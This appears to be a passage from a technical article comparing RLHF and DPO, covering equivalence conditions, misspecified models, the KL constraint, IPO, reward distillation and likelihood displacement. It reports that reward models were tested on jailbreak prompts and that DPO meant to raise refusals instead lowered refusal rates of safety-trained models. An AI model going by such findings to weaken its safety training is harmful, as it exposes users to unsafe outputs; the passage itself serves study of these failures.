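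Disagreement also arises when the same people label by different standards. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, half of the labels mark the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both gets no input indicating which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested explicit reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time.

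They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. On the mixed labels, the response accounted for 53% of the variation in these scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. The lower figure made the missing information detectable even though no one had recorded it. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score from the bottom of the range cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. A single implicit reward does not allow this, because one log-ratio cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and the other half reject.

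## When do reward-based and direct training have the same solution?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the labels, the data and the models meet certain conditions. Together, the following five are enough for both methods to reach $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the true reward:

1. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward $r^*$.
2. The comparisons cover every response that the reference model can produce, and link all the responses to a prompt with one another, directly or through other responses.
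3. The reward model can represent $r^*$, up to a shift for each prompt, and the policy can represent $\pi^*$. In other words, both are realisable.
4. Every compared pair has unlimited labels.
5. Training finds the exact optimum of each objective.

To see why, take a pair of responses whose true reward gap is $\Delta$. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, the first response wins a share $\sigma(\Delta)$ of the comparisons. If a model gives the pair a gap of $g$, its average loss on the pair is

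$$\ell(g)=-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(g)-\sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ is $\sigma(g)-\sigma(\Delta)$, so the loss is lowest at $g=\Delta$. An explicit reward model that matches every gap equals $r^*$ up to a constant for each prompt, and the second stage then produces $\pi^*$. In DPO, $g$ is the implicit reward gap, so the same minimum fixes the ratio of the policy's probabilities for each compared pair. If the comparisons link all the responses, these ratios determine the whole distribution, which is $\pi^*$. The earlier dataset compared only B with C, so it did not determine the probability of A.

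Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO have the same solution even when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the right answer, provided that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards, up to shifts, as the policy can express implicitly. Both methods then minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards, so they learn the same reward. Any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the second stage of RLHF returns the policy that DPO found directly.

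This argument doesn't require Bradley–Terry labels or a particular amount of data, as long as the loss has a single minimum up to shifts. If annotators disagree about whether to mention the Pell Grant, as in the earlier example, both methods learn the majority's reward and make the same mistake.

### Must the optimum favor every preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the standard derivation hides another condition. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. By the log-odds identity from the previous section, this requires

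$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the dataset. A reference model that strongly favors the losing response would break the equivalence.

The calculation above contradicts the "only if" part, because the loss $\ell(g)$ is lowest where the implicit gap equals the true gap, whichever response the resulting policy favors. The error is in the second half of the proof, which takes a pair for which $\pi^*$ favors the loser, raises the log-odds of the winner by a small $2\epsilon$, and leaves the policy unchanged on all other prompts. The loss on the pair falls from $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ to $-\log\sigma(\Delta+2\beta\epsilon)$, so the proof concludes that $\pi^*$ doesn't minimise the DPO loss. But this comparison includes only the labels in which the preferred response won. Under the Bradley–Terry model the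 other response wins some of the time, and the loss on those labels goes up.

With $\beta=0.1$ and a true gap of 0.3, the earlier pair whose preferred response starts out 100 times less likely violates the proposed condition, because ranking it correctly requires an implicit gap above 0.46. Raising the implicit gap from 0.30 to 0.46 lowers the loss from 0.554 to 0.489 on the labels that favor the preferred response, but these are only 57% of the labels. Over all labels, the loss rises from 0.682 to 0.685. With unlimited data, DPO therefore leaves this pair in the wrong order, just as RLHF does.

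The faulty step also never uses the fact that $\pi^*$ favors the loser. It would therefore apply equally to a pair that $\pi^*$ ranks correctly, which would contradict the first half of the theorem, that $\pi^*$ minimises the DPO loss when the condition holds. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of the log-odds, but claim that DPO's optimum pushes the winner's log-odds to infinity. This occurs when the preferred response wins every time, and it then occurs for correctly ranked pairs too. Later in the same appendix, their formula for DPO's optimal log-odds is identical to the one for RLHF.

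They also argue that DPO gets stuck because its gradient weakens before the ranking becomes correct. How much it weakens depends on the reference model. When the two responses become equally likely, the gradient's weight is 0.39 if the reference model favored the loser by 4.6 nats, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If it favored the loser by 50 nats, the weight is 0.007. But a weak gradient is often consistent with the objective. In the 50-nat case, the optimum itself favors the winner only if the reward gap exceeds 5, which means the winner is chosen in more than 99% of the labels.

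The solution that the two methods share can still rank the rejected response too high. In a test with Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues estimated that the RLHF optimum would give the rejected response at least as much probability as the preferred one in 45.5% of pairs. The reward term $\Delta/\beta$ averaged only 0.20 nats, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69.

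The first of these figures looks too small. It implies an average reward gap of 0.02, and with that gap the better response would win only 50.5% of Bradley–Terry comparisons. The scores were probably not on a Bradley–Terry scale. A larger scale would lower the 45.5%, though perhaps not by much. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would still be in the wrong order with a true gap of 1 in every pair.

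Making the policy favor every preferred response requires changing the objective. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a bonus for the preferred response's log-odds to the RLHF objective. In the training loss, this bonus becomes a margin that the implicit reward gap has to exceed. To test CPO, they degraded the reference model by training it to imitate rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained with DPO and CPO on the rest. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO, and 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO.

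These results suggest that a margin can help when the reference model is bad, which is compatible with DPO and RLHF having the same optimum. It is less clear what this particular formula for the margin contributes. The margin is proportional to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which, taken literally, is extremely large for any long response, so every pair would keep its full weight throughout training.

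### When the models cannot represent the answer

The third condition, realisability, is doubtful for any real language model, because the model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. A network's *policy class* is the set of policies it can represent with some setting of its weights, and a reward model's *reward class* is the set of reward functions it can represent in the same way. A class is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the right policy or reward function.

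Shi and colleagues work out what happens when one or both classes are misspecified, still assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each method by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
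| **Policy class is misspecified** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can be better; they tie if the classes match |

The top left cell is the ideal case. For the bottom left cell, suppose three responses have true rewards 12, 12 and 0, the reference model is uniform and $\beta=1$. The policy class has one parameter $x$, between −4 and 4, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability above the third's therefore lowers the second's below the third's by the same factor. The first and second responses win equally often against the third in the labeled comparisons, so their effects cancel and DPO stays at $x=0$.

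Because RLHF has learned the rewards, it can increase the objective by making one of the two good responses less likely. At $x=4$, the first response has a probability of 87%, the third 12% and the second 2%. The objective is 9.93, compared with 8.00 at $x=0$.

Collecting new labels doesn't necessarily help. *Online DPO* repeatedly collects labels on responses sampled from the current policy, but Shi and colleagues show that it also stays at $x=0$ here, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO imitate the RLHF objective.

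In the top right cell, the reward model has the same restriction, so its score for the third response is always the average of the other two. The best fit to the labels is then a constant reward. This favours no response over another, so the second stage returns the reference model. DPO with an unrestricted policy fits all three gaps and reaches the optimum. This case could arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

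When the reward and policy classes are both misspecified and don't match, which method does better can depend on luck. In one construction, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks the second response below the third. DPO again stays at the uniform policy, with an objective value of 0.667. RLHF reaches 0.729 with the wrong reward, because that reward happens to break the tie that keeps DPO at the uniform policy.

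In another construction, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about 5 millionths. These examples prove that no general ranking exists, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

Online DPO can beat both methods when the classes match. If the rewards in the first example are changed to 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO stops at $x\approx1.5$, with an objective of about 15.6, because the comparisons between the second and third responses pull $x$ back down. As online DPO raises $x$, the policy produces the second response less often, so these comparisons become rare. Online DPO ends at $x=4$, with an objective of about 20.3.

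### Is the reward or the policy harder to represent?

Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely to be misspecified than reward models. A reward model reads the complete response and only has to output $r^*$. An optimal policy also has to reflect the value $V^*$ from the previous section at every token, and $V^*$ depends on both the reward and the reference model. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. If this is right, the bottom left cell of the table is closer to practice than the top right one, at least when the two models are the same size.

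They tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and safe answers. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. To make a weak policy, they froze the first half of its layers. They used the true reward itself as the strong reward model, and made a weak one by training only the last layer block and the output head. RLHF did better than online DPO with a strong reward model and a weak policy, and worse with a weak reward model and a strong policy. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to their reward model being weaker than the policy.

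The pattern fits the theory, but freezing layers makes a network harder to train as well as less expressive, and the strong reward model needed no training. The experiment can't separate these effects from those of misspecification.

RLHF and online DPO can have the same optimum, but training may not approach it equally well with both. Shi and colleagues showed that online DPO with a suitable sampler follows approximately the same gradient as RLHF, with an error that can grow with the range of the rewards. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, using a strong reward model and a strong policy, RLHF gained a clear advantage at the largest scale.

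### DPO as a weighted projection

The example in which DPO never changes the policy depends on an exact tie. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object to this tie in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* and show that without it, DPO can produce a policy worse than the reference model.

They start from a general description of what DPO does when the policy class is too small. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times the dataset compares response $i$ with response $j$. With unlimited data, DPO finds

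$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

for a single prompt, and the sum extends over prompts in the same way. Each term compares the true probability that $i$ beats $j$ with the probability under the reward $r$. The formula follows from the loss $\ell(g)$, which exceeds its own minimum by exactly this divergence.

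DPO therefore projects the true reward $r^*$ onto the set $\mathcal{R}$, picking the member closest to $r^*$. If $r^*$ is in the set, up to a shift for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, some gaps have to be wrong, and which ones depends on the counts $n_{ij}$, because each pair's weight is proportional to how often the dataset compares it.

In their example there are three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it has a single parameter $\theta$. The reference model is uniform, with $\theta=0$ and an expected reward of 2. Up to a shift, the implicit rewards are

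$$\hat r_\theta=(\beta\theta,\;-\beta\theta,\;0)$$

The true rewards don't fit this pattern because $a_3$ has the lowest true reward, but in the class its reward is always halfway between the other two.

Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The true gap is 1, so DPO chooses $\beta\theta=1$. At $\beta=2$ this gives $\theta=0.5$, and the probabilities become

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(1.649,\;0.607,\;1)}{3.255}\approx(0.51,\;0.19,\;0.31)$$

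The expected reward is $2\times0.51+3\times0.19+1\times0.31\approx1.88$ (from the unrounded probabilities), below the reference model's 2. The policy has learned the dominant pair perfectly, but increasing $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the best response, $a_2$, from 0.33 to 0.19, and few labels reveal this drop.

Gopalan and colleagues compare this with RLHF by approximating the RLHF objective near the reference model. They replace the expected reward by a straight line in $\theta$ and the KL divergence by a parabola, which is accurate when $\beta$ is large. For one parameter, the optimum of this approximation is

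$$\theta\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*,f)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(f)},\qquad f=(1,-1,0)$$

where $f$ records how the log-probability of each response changes with $\theta$. The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression of the true rewards on $f$, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Here the covariance is $(2-3)/3=-1/3$ and the variance is $2/3$, so the slope is $-0.5$ and $\theta=-0.25$ at $\beta=2$. The expected reward rises to about 2.09. Solving the RLHF problem exactly gives $\theta\approx-0.33$ and an expected reward of 2.13.

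RLHF also projects the true reward onto what the policy can express, but it weights each response by its probability under the reference model, regardless of how often the annotators saw it. The table shows how much DPO's solution depends on the dataset. The last column subtracts the KL penalty, still at $\beta=2$.

| | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
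| DPO, nearly all comparisons $a_1$–$a_3$ | 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons $a_1$–$a_2$ | −0.25 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons $a_2$–$a_3$ | −1.00 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three | −0.21 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| RLHF, exact optimum | −0.33 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

When $a_2$–$a_3$ dominates, the policy moves in the right direction but much too far. Its expected reward is the highest in the table, but the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

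RLHF with a correctly learned reward can't have a lower expected reward than the reference model. The reference model is in the policy class and has a KL divergence of zero, so the objective at the RLHF optimum is at least the reference model's expected reward. The optimum's expected reward equals that objective plus the KL penalty, so it is at least as high. But if the reward model had the same restriction as the policy here, it would learn the same distorted reward as DPO, and RLHF would also end at $\theta=0.5$.

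The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so poor coverage of responses isn't the cause of the failure. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage in this sense isn't sufficient for DPO to find the optimum. However, the example only works if some pairs are compared more often than others. If both responses in each pair came from the uniform reference model, as their general setup assumes, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve on the reference model. The risk is greater for datasets whose responses come from other models.

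### Adding the missing freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO. It gives every response in the dataset an adjustable number $\delta$, which it adds to the implicit reward in the DPO loss. The method discards these numbers after training and keeps only the policy.

If $\delta$ were unrestricted, it could fit all the labels by itself, and training would not need to change the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only changes to the reward that do not affect the approximate RLHF solution. In the example, this means $\delta$ must have zero covariance with $f$, so $\delta$ must be the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$.

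Setting $\theta=-0.25$ gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 at $\beta=2$. Adding $\delta=(1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$ gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards shifted by 1. All the reward gaps are now correct, so the loss is at its minimum however often each pair occurs, provided the comparisons link all three responses. No other value of $\theta$ achieves this, because $\delta$ can't change the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

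For a language model, AuxDPO replaces the strict restriction with a penalty estimated from the responses in the dataset. It adds $2n$ numbers for $n$ preference pairs, which is few compared with the billions of weights in the model.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, measuring how often the model favored the right response in a pair. In one setting, they trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, either RewardBench 2 or MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled preferences, and tested on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. AuxDPO improved on the starting model by more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, test and setting, though another variant of DPO beat AuxDPO in one.

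Llama 3.1 8B also answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself, with an accuracy of 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, and training on MMLU-Pro raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are substantial, but the reported comparisons don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moves the policy towards the RLHF solution. AuxDPO's auxiliary variables could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing label noise.

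### How many labels each method needs

Shi and colleagues argue that even when both classes contain the right answer, DPO needs more data than reward-based training to find it, again because a policy has to represent more than the reward.

They prove this for a task with two-token responses. The model describes each token by $d$ features, and the first token's part of the reward depends on only $k$ of them. An explicit reward model has to find these $k$ numbers. A policy also has to account for how good the second token is likely to be, which by design depends on all $d$ features of the first token, so DPO has to estimate $d$ numbers. The proof simplifies the problem by giving both methods the correct parameters for the second token.

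With $n$ labelled pairs, the average squared error in DPO's reward gaps is at least of order $d/n$. The reward model's error can be of order $k\log d/n$ if the model is the best fit among all rewards that use at most $k$ features. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

Finding the best set of $k$ features is generally impractical when $d$ is large. For a practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is smaller than $d/n$ only if $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, but the lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be above about $d^2\log d$. These ranges don't overlap, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method.

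The size of the advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, $d$ is then only about 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as $k\log d$.

The proof also seems to give the reward model information that DPO lacks. The second-token features that the reward model uses already contain the complicated part of the task, which depends on all $d$ features, while the lower bound assumes that this part is unavailable to DPO. A version of DPO that calculated this part from the same features, and then searched for a correction with $k$ numbers, would apparently have the same advantage as the reward model. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, but ordinary reward-model training doesn't search for sparse solutions either.

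An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the broader claim. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, using separate runs for labels marking the better answer and labels marking the safer one. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. The explicit reward model did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell, for both kinds of label. One would expect this if DPO has more to learn from each label, but the experiment didn't test whether sparsity was the reason.

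## Does direct training keep the KL constraint when data are limited?

DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but training never computes a KL divergence. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) states the common view that DPO incorporates KL regularisation implicitly, with strength $\beta$. This holds if labels are unlimited and the comparisons cover every response. Otherwise, a policy can have almost no loss and still be very far from the reference model.

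*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference model requires samples from the current policy, and DPO doesn't collect any. Samples from the reference model would be enough to estimate the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but RLHF doesn't penalise that divergence.

### One pair of responses

Write $h$ for the difference between the log-ratios of two responses:

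$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, $\beta$ controls how far DPO moves the policy from the reference model. Suppose three of four annotators favor $y_1$ over $y_2$. Let $h$ be the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ under the policy minus the same log-odds under the reference model, so that the implicit reward gap is $\beta h$. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=3/4$, or $\beta h=\ln 3\approx1.10$. At $\beta=0.1$, $h$ is about 11 nats, so the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. At $\beta=1$, it only triples them.

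If all four annotators favor $y_1$, the average loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$. For any $\beta>0$, this keeps falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum. The loss reaches 0.01 at an $h$ of 46 nats when $\beta=0.1$ and 4.6 nats when $\beta=1$.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO can fail to enforce the KL constraint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite reward gap can make a preference certain, and an infinite gap outweighs a KL penalty with any finite coefficient. The same problem arises when an uncertain preference looks certain because there are few labels. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, four labels will all favor it 41% of the time. With only one label, the data always look unanimous, and 20% of the time they favor the wrong response. At $\beta=0.1$, the correct value of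 $h$ is about 14 nats, but the optimum for unanimous labels gives the response that no label favored a probability of zero.

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that in ordinary DPO the label also shows only which response was preferred, not how strongly, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one have the same effect on the loss.

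An explicit reward model has the same problem in theory, because its loss also has no minimum when the labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that two-stage RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model and underfit it. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this accidental protection.

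### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed the reward to remove the infinite gap. In Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the reward of a response is the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the data distribution. This probability lies between 0 and 1 however certain the preferences are. The objective is the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, where $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$.

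With only two responses, equally common in the data, a response that always wins has a reward of 0.75, because half of its opponents are copies of itself and it beats those half the time. The other response has a reward of 0.25. The optimal policy has a log-ratio difference equal to the reward gap divided by $\tau$, which is $1/(2\tau)$. This is also the target in the loss for a labelled pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

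The loss rises on both sides of the target, so it also penalizes a policy that separates the two responses too strongly. If three of four labels favor $y_1$, three of the targets for $h$ are $1/(2\tau)$ and one is $-1/(2\tau)$, and the best value of $h$ is their average, $1/(4\tau)$. The table compares the best values of $h$, in nats, for DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and IPO at $\tau=0.1$.

| Share of labels favoring $y_1$ | DPO | IPO |
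|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The two coefficients apply to rewards on different scales, so it is more useful to compare values within each column. Raising agreement from 99% to 100% hardly changes the optimum for IPO, but leaves DPO with no optimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses, with one preference label for each pair and labels that ranked the responses consistently. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every penalty strength $\tau$ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as they raised $\tau$. Minimising the IPO loss on those three labels at $\tau=1$ gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, from the most to the least preferred response.

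IPO doesn't guarantee the right ranking either, because its target is relative to the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model's log-probability for the loser exceeds the winner's by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO could correct the ranking if the loser starts out 100 times as likely as the winner, but not if it starts out 150 times as likely.

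Other variants add a margin to the DPO loss. One is Constrained Preference Optimization, which Yang and colleagues reduce to DPO by setting the margin's coefficient to zero. In this method, a larger margin increases the optimal reward gap, but when the labels are unanimous, there is still no finite gap that minimizes the loss.

### When the best policies avoid the preferred responses

The DPO loss constrains the ratio between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, so both can become rare. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the implicit reward gap goes to infinity on every pair, for any positive $\beta$, when no response occurs in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy can set the probability of every response separately. In the limit, a policy minimises the loss if it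 gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response any probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to text that never appeared in the dataset.

Suppose the dataset in the earlier example contains only one comparison, in which C was preferred to B. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.001, B one in a billion and A the rest has an implicit reward gap of about 14 between C and B at $\beta=1$, so its loss is below one millionth. Yet it produces A, the worst of the three responses, 99.9% of the time, and produces C 200 times less often than the reference model does.

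Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches such a solution but can't change which solution it approaches. This is true when labels are unanimous, but less so for the divided labels above.

The existence of bad optima doesn't tell us that training finds them, so they also followed gradient descent in a very simple model, which draws each word independently of the others. Suppose its vocabulary is "good", "clear", "short" and "answer", all equally likely at first. The winner is "good clear answer" and the loser is "good short answer". The shared words cancel from the loss, so each step only raises the score of "clear" and lowers that of "short" by the same amount, $t$ in total. The winner's probability is

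$$\pi(y_w)=\frac{e^{t}}{(2+e^{t}+e^{-t})^3}$$

It begins at 1.6%, rises to 2.2% and then falls, reaching 0.03% at $t=4$. By then the model writes "clear clear clear" 90% of the time. The log-ratio difference is $2t$, or 8 nats, so at $\beta=0.1$ the implicit reward gap is still only 0.8. Even a three-to-one split of the labels would not stop training until the gap reached 1.1. (Fisch and colleagues prove a steady decline only for an upper bound on the winner's probability, which is why the probability itself can rise at first.)

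Real language models depend on context and behave less simply than this example, but it shows why training on similar responses is risky. The loss acts only on what distinguishes the winner from the loser, so training can strengthen that feature while making the winner less likely.

Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model $r_\phi$ first and then fit the implicit reward to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)-\beta h(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

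This method is called *reward distillation*. It needs no reinforcement learning, and since a reward model outputs finite numbers, every pair has a finite target. If the training pairs include all possible responses, the policy that minimizes the loss is the exact RLHF optimum for $r_\phi$. A pessimistic version uses several reward models to guard against errors in any one of them. It also penalizes the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, whereas RLHF penalizes only the divergence in the other direction.

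Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They relabelled the data with a reward model that they treated as ground truth and that favored longer summaries. They then chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When it won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. Adding the extra KL penalty to DPO without distillation did not give the same benefit, so the finite targets, or the reward model's robustness to the bias, probably mattered more.

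On a dialogue dataset with no deliberate bias, the version with several reward models won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. The difference would have been far larger if DPO had ended up near the degenerate optima. Hyperparameters and checkpoints were chosen on validation data, which would have ruled out the worst policies.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probability of the winning responses often falls in full-size language models too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of these responses falls along with the loss. The earlier explanation was that winning responses resemble samples from the reference model, whose average implicit reward has to fall. That explains a decline but doesn't show which responses become more probable.

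Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After one round of imitating the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
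|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", also "yes", "Yeah" |

The difference in the first row is harmless because a reader would hardly notice it. In the third row, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it say "Yes". Results were similar without the imitation step, and with IPO instead of DPO.

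This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a vector $v$, has a fixed vector $w$ for each token, and scores each token by the inner product $\langle w,v\rangle$. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves $v$ in the direction $w_{\text{winner}}-w_{\text{loser}}$. This raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction, which may not include the winner.

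In a two-dimensional example, "No" is $(1,-1)$, "Never" is $(1,-2)$ and "Yes" is $(1,1)$, where the second coordinate runs from refusal to agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0,1)$, which points towards agreement. Moving $v$ two units that way changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 2, −2 and −4. If their probabilities began at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at about 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen by 2 nats, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

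For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the vectors $v$ that the model computes at each position in the winner and in the loser. Calling the sums $S_w$ and $S_l$, they define a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

Researchers scored all the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

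The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and marked refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of cases both responses were refusals, so another reward model chose the better one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

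Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the winners also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. These remedies act directly on the data or the winners' probabilities. The reference model and $\beta$, present throughout, had not prevented the drop.

The refusal experiment is an unusually bad case because its responses are nearly identical and it uses few prompts. Since DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Song and colleagues argue that when both responses in a pair are mediocre, lowering the probability of both can even be right, provided that the model generalises well enough to move that probability to better responses rather than worse ones.

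### A low loss with an unbounded KL

Even if every pair had a finite target, the DPO loss would not fully enforce the KL constraint. Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third response, $y_3$. Suppose also that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally good, and that unlimited labels comparing them split evenly. Every policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability has the lowest possible DPO loss. One such policy produces $y_3$ 99% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

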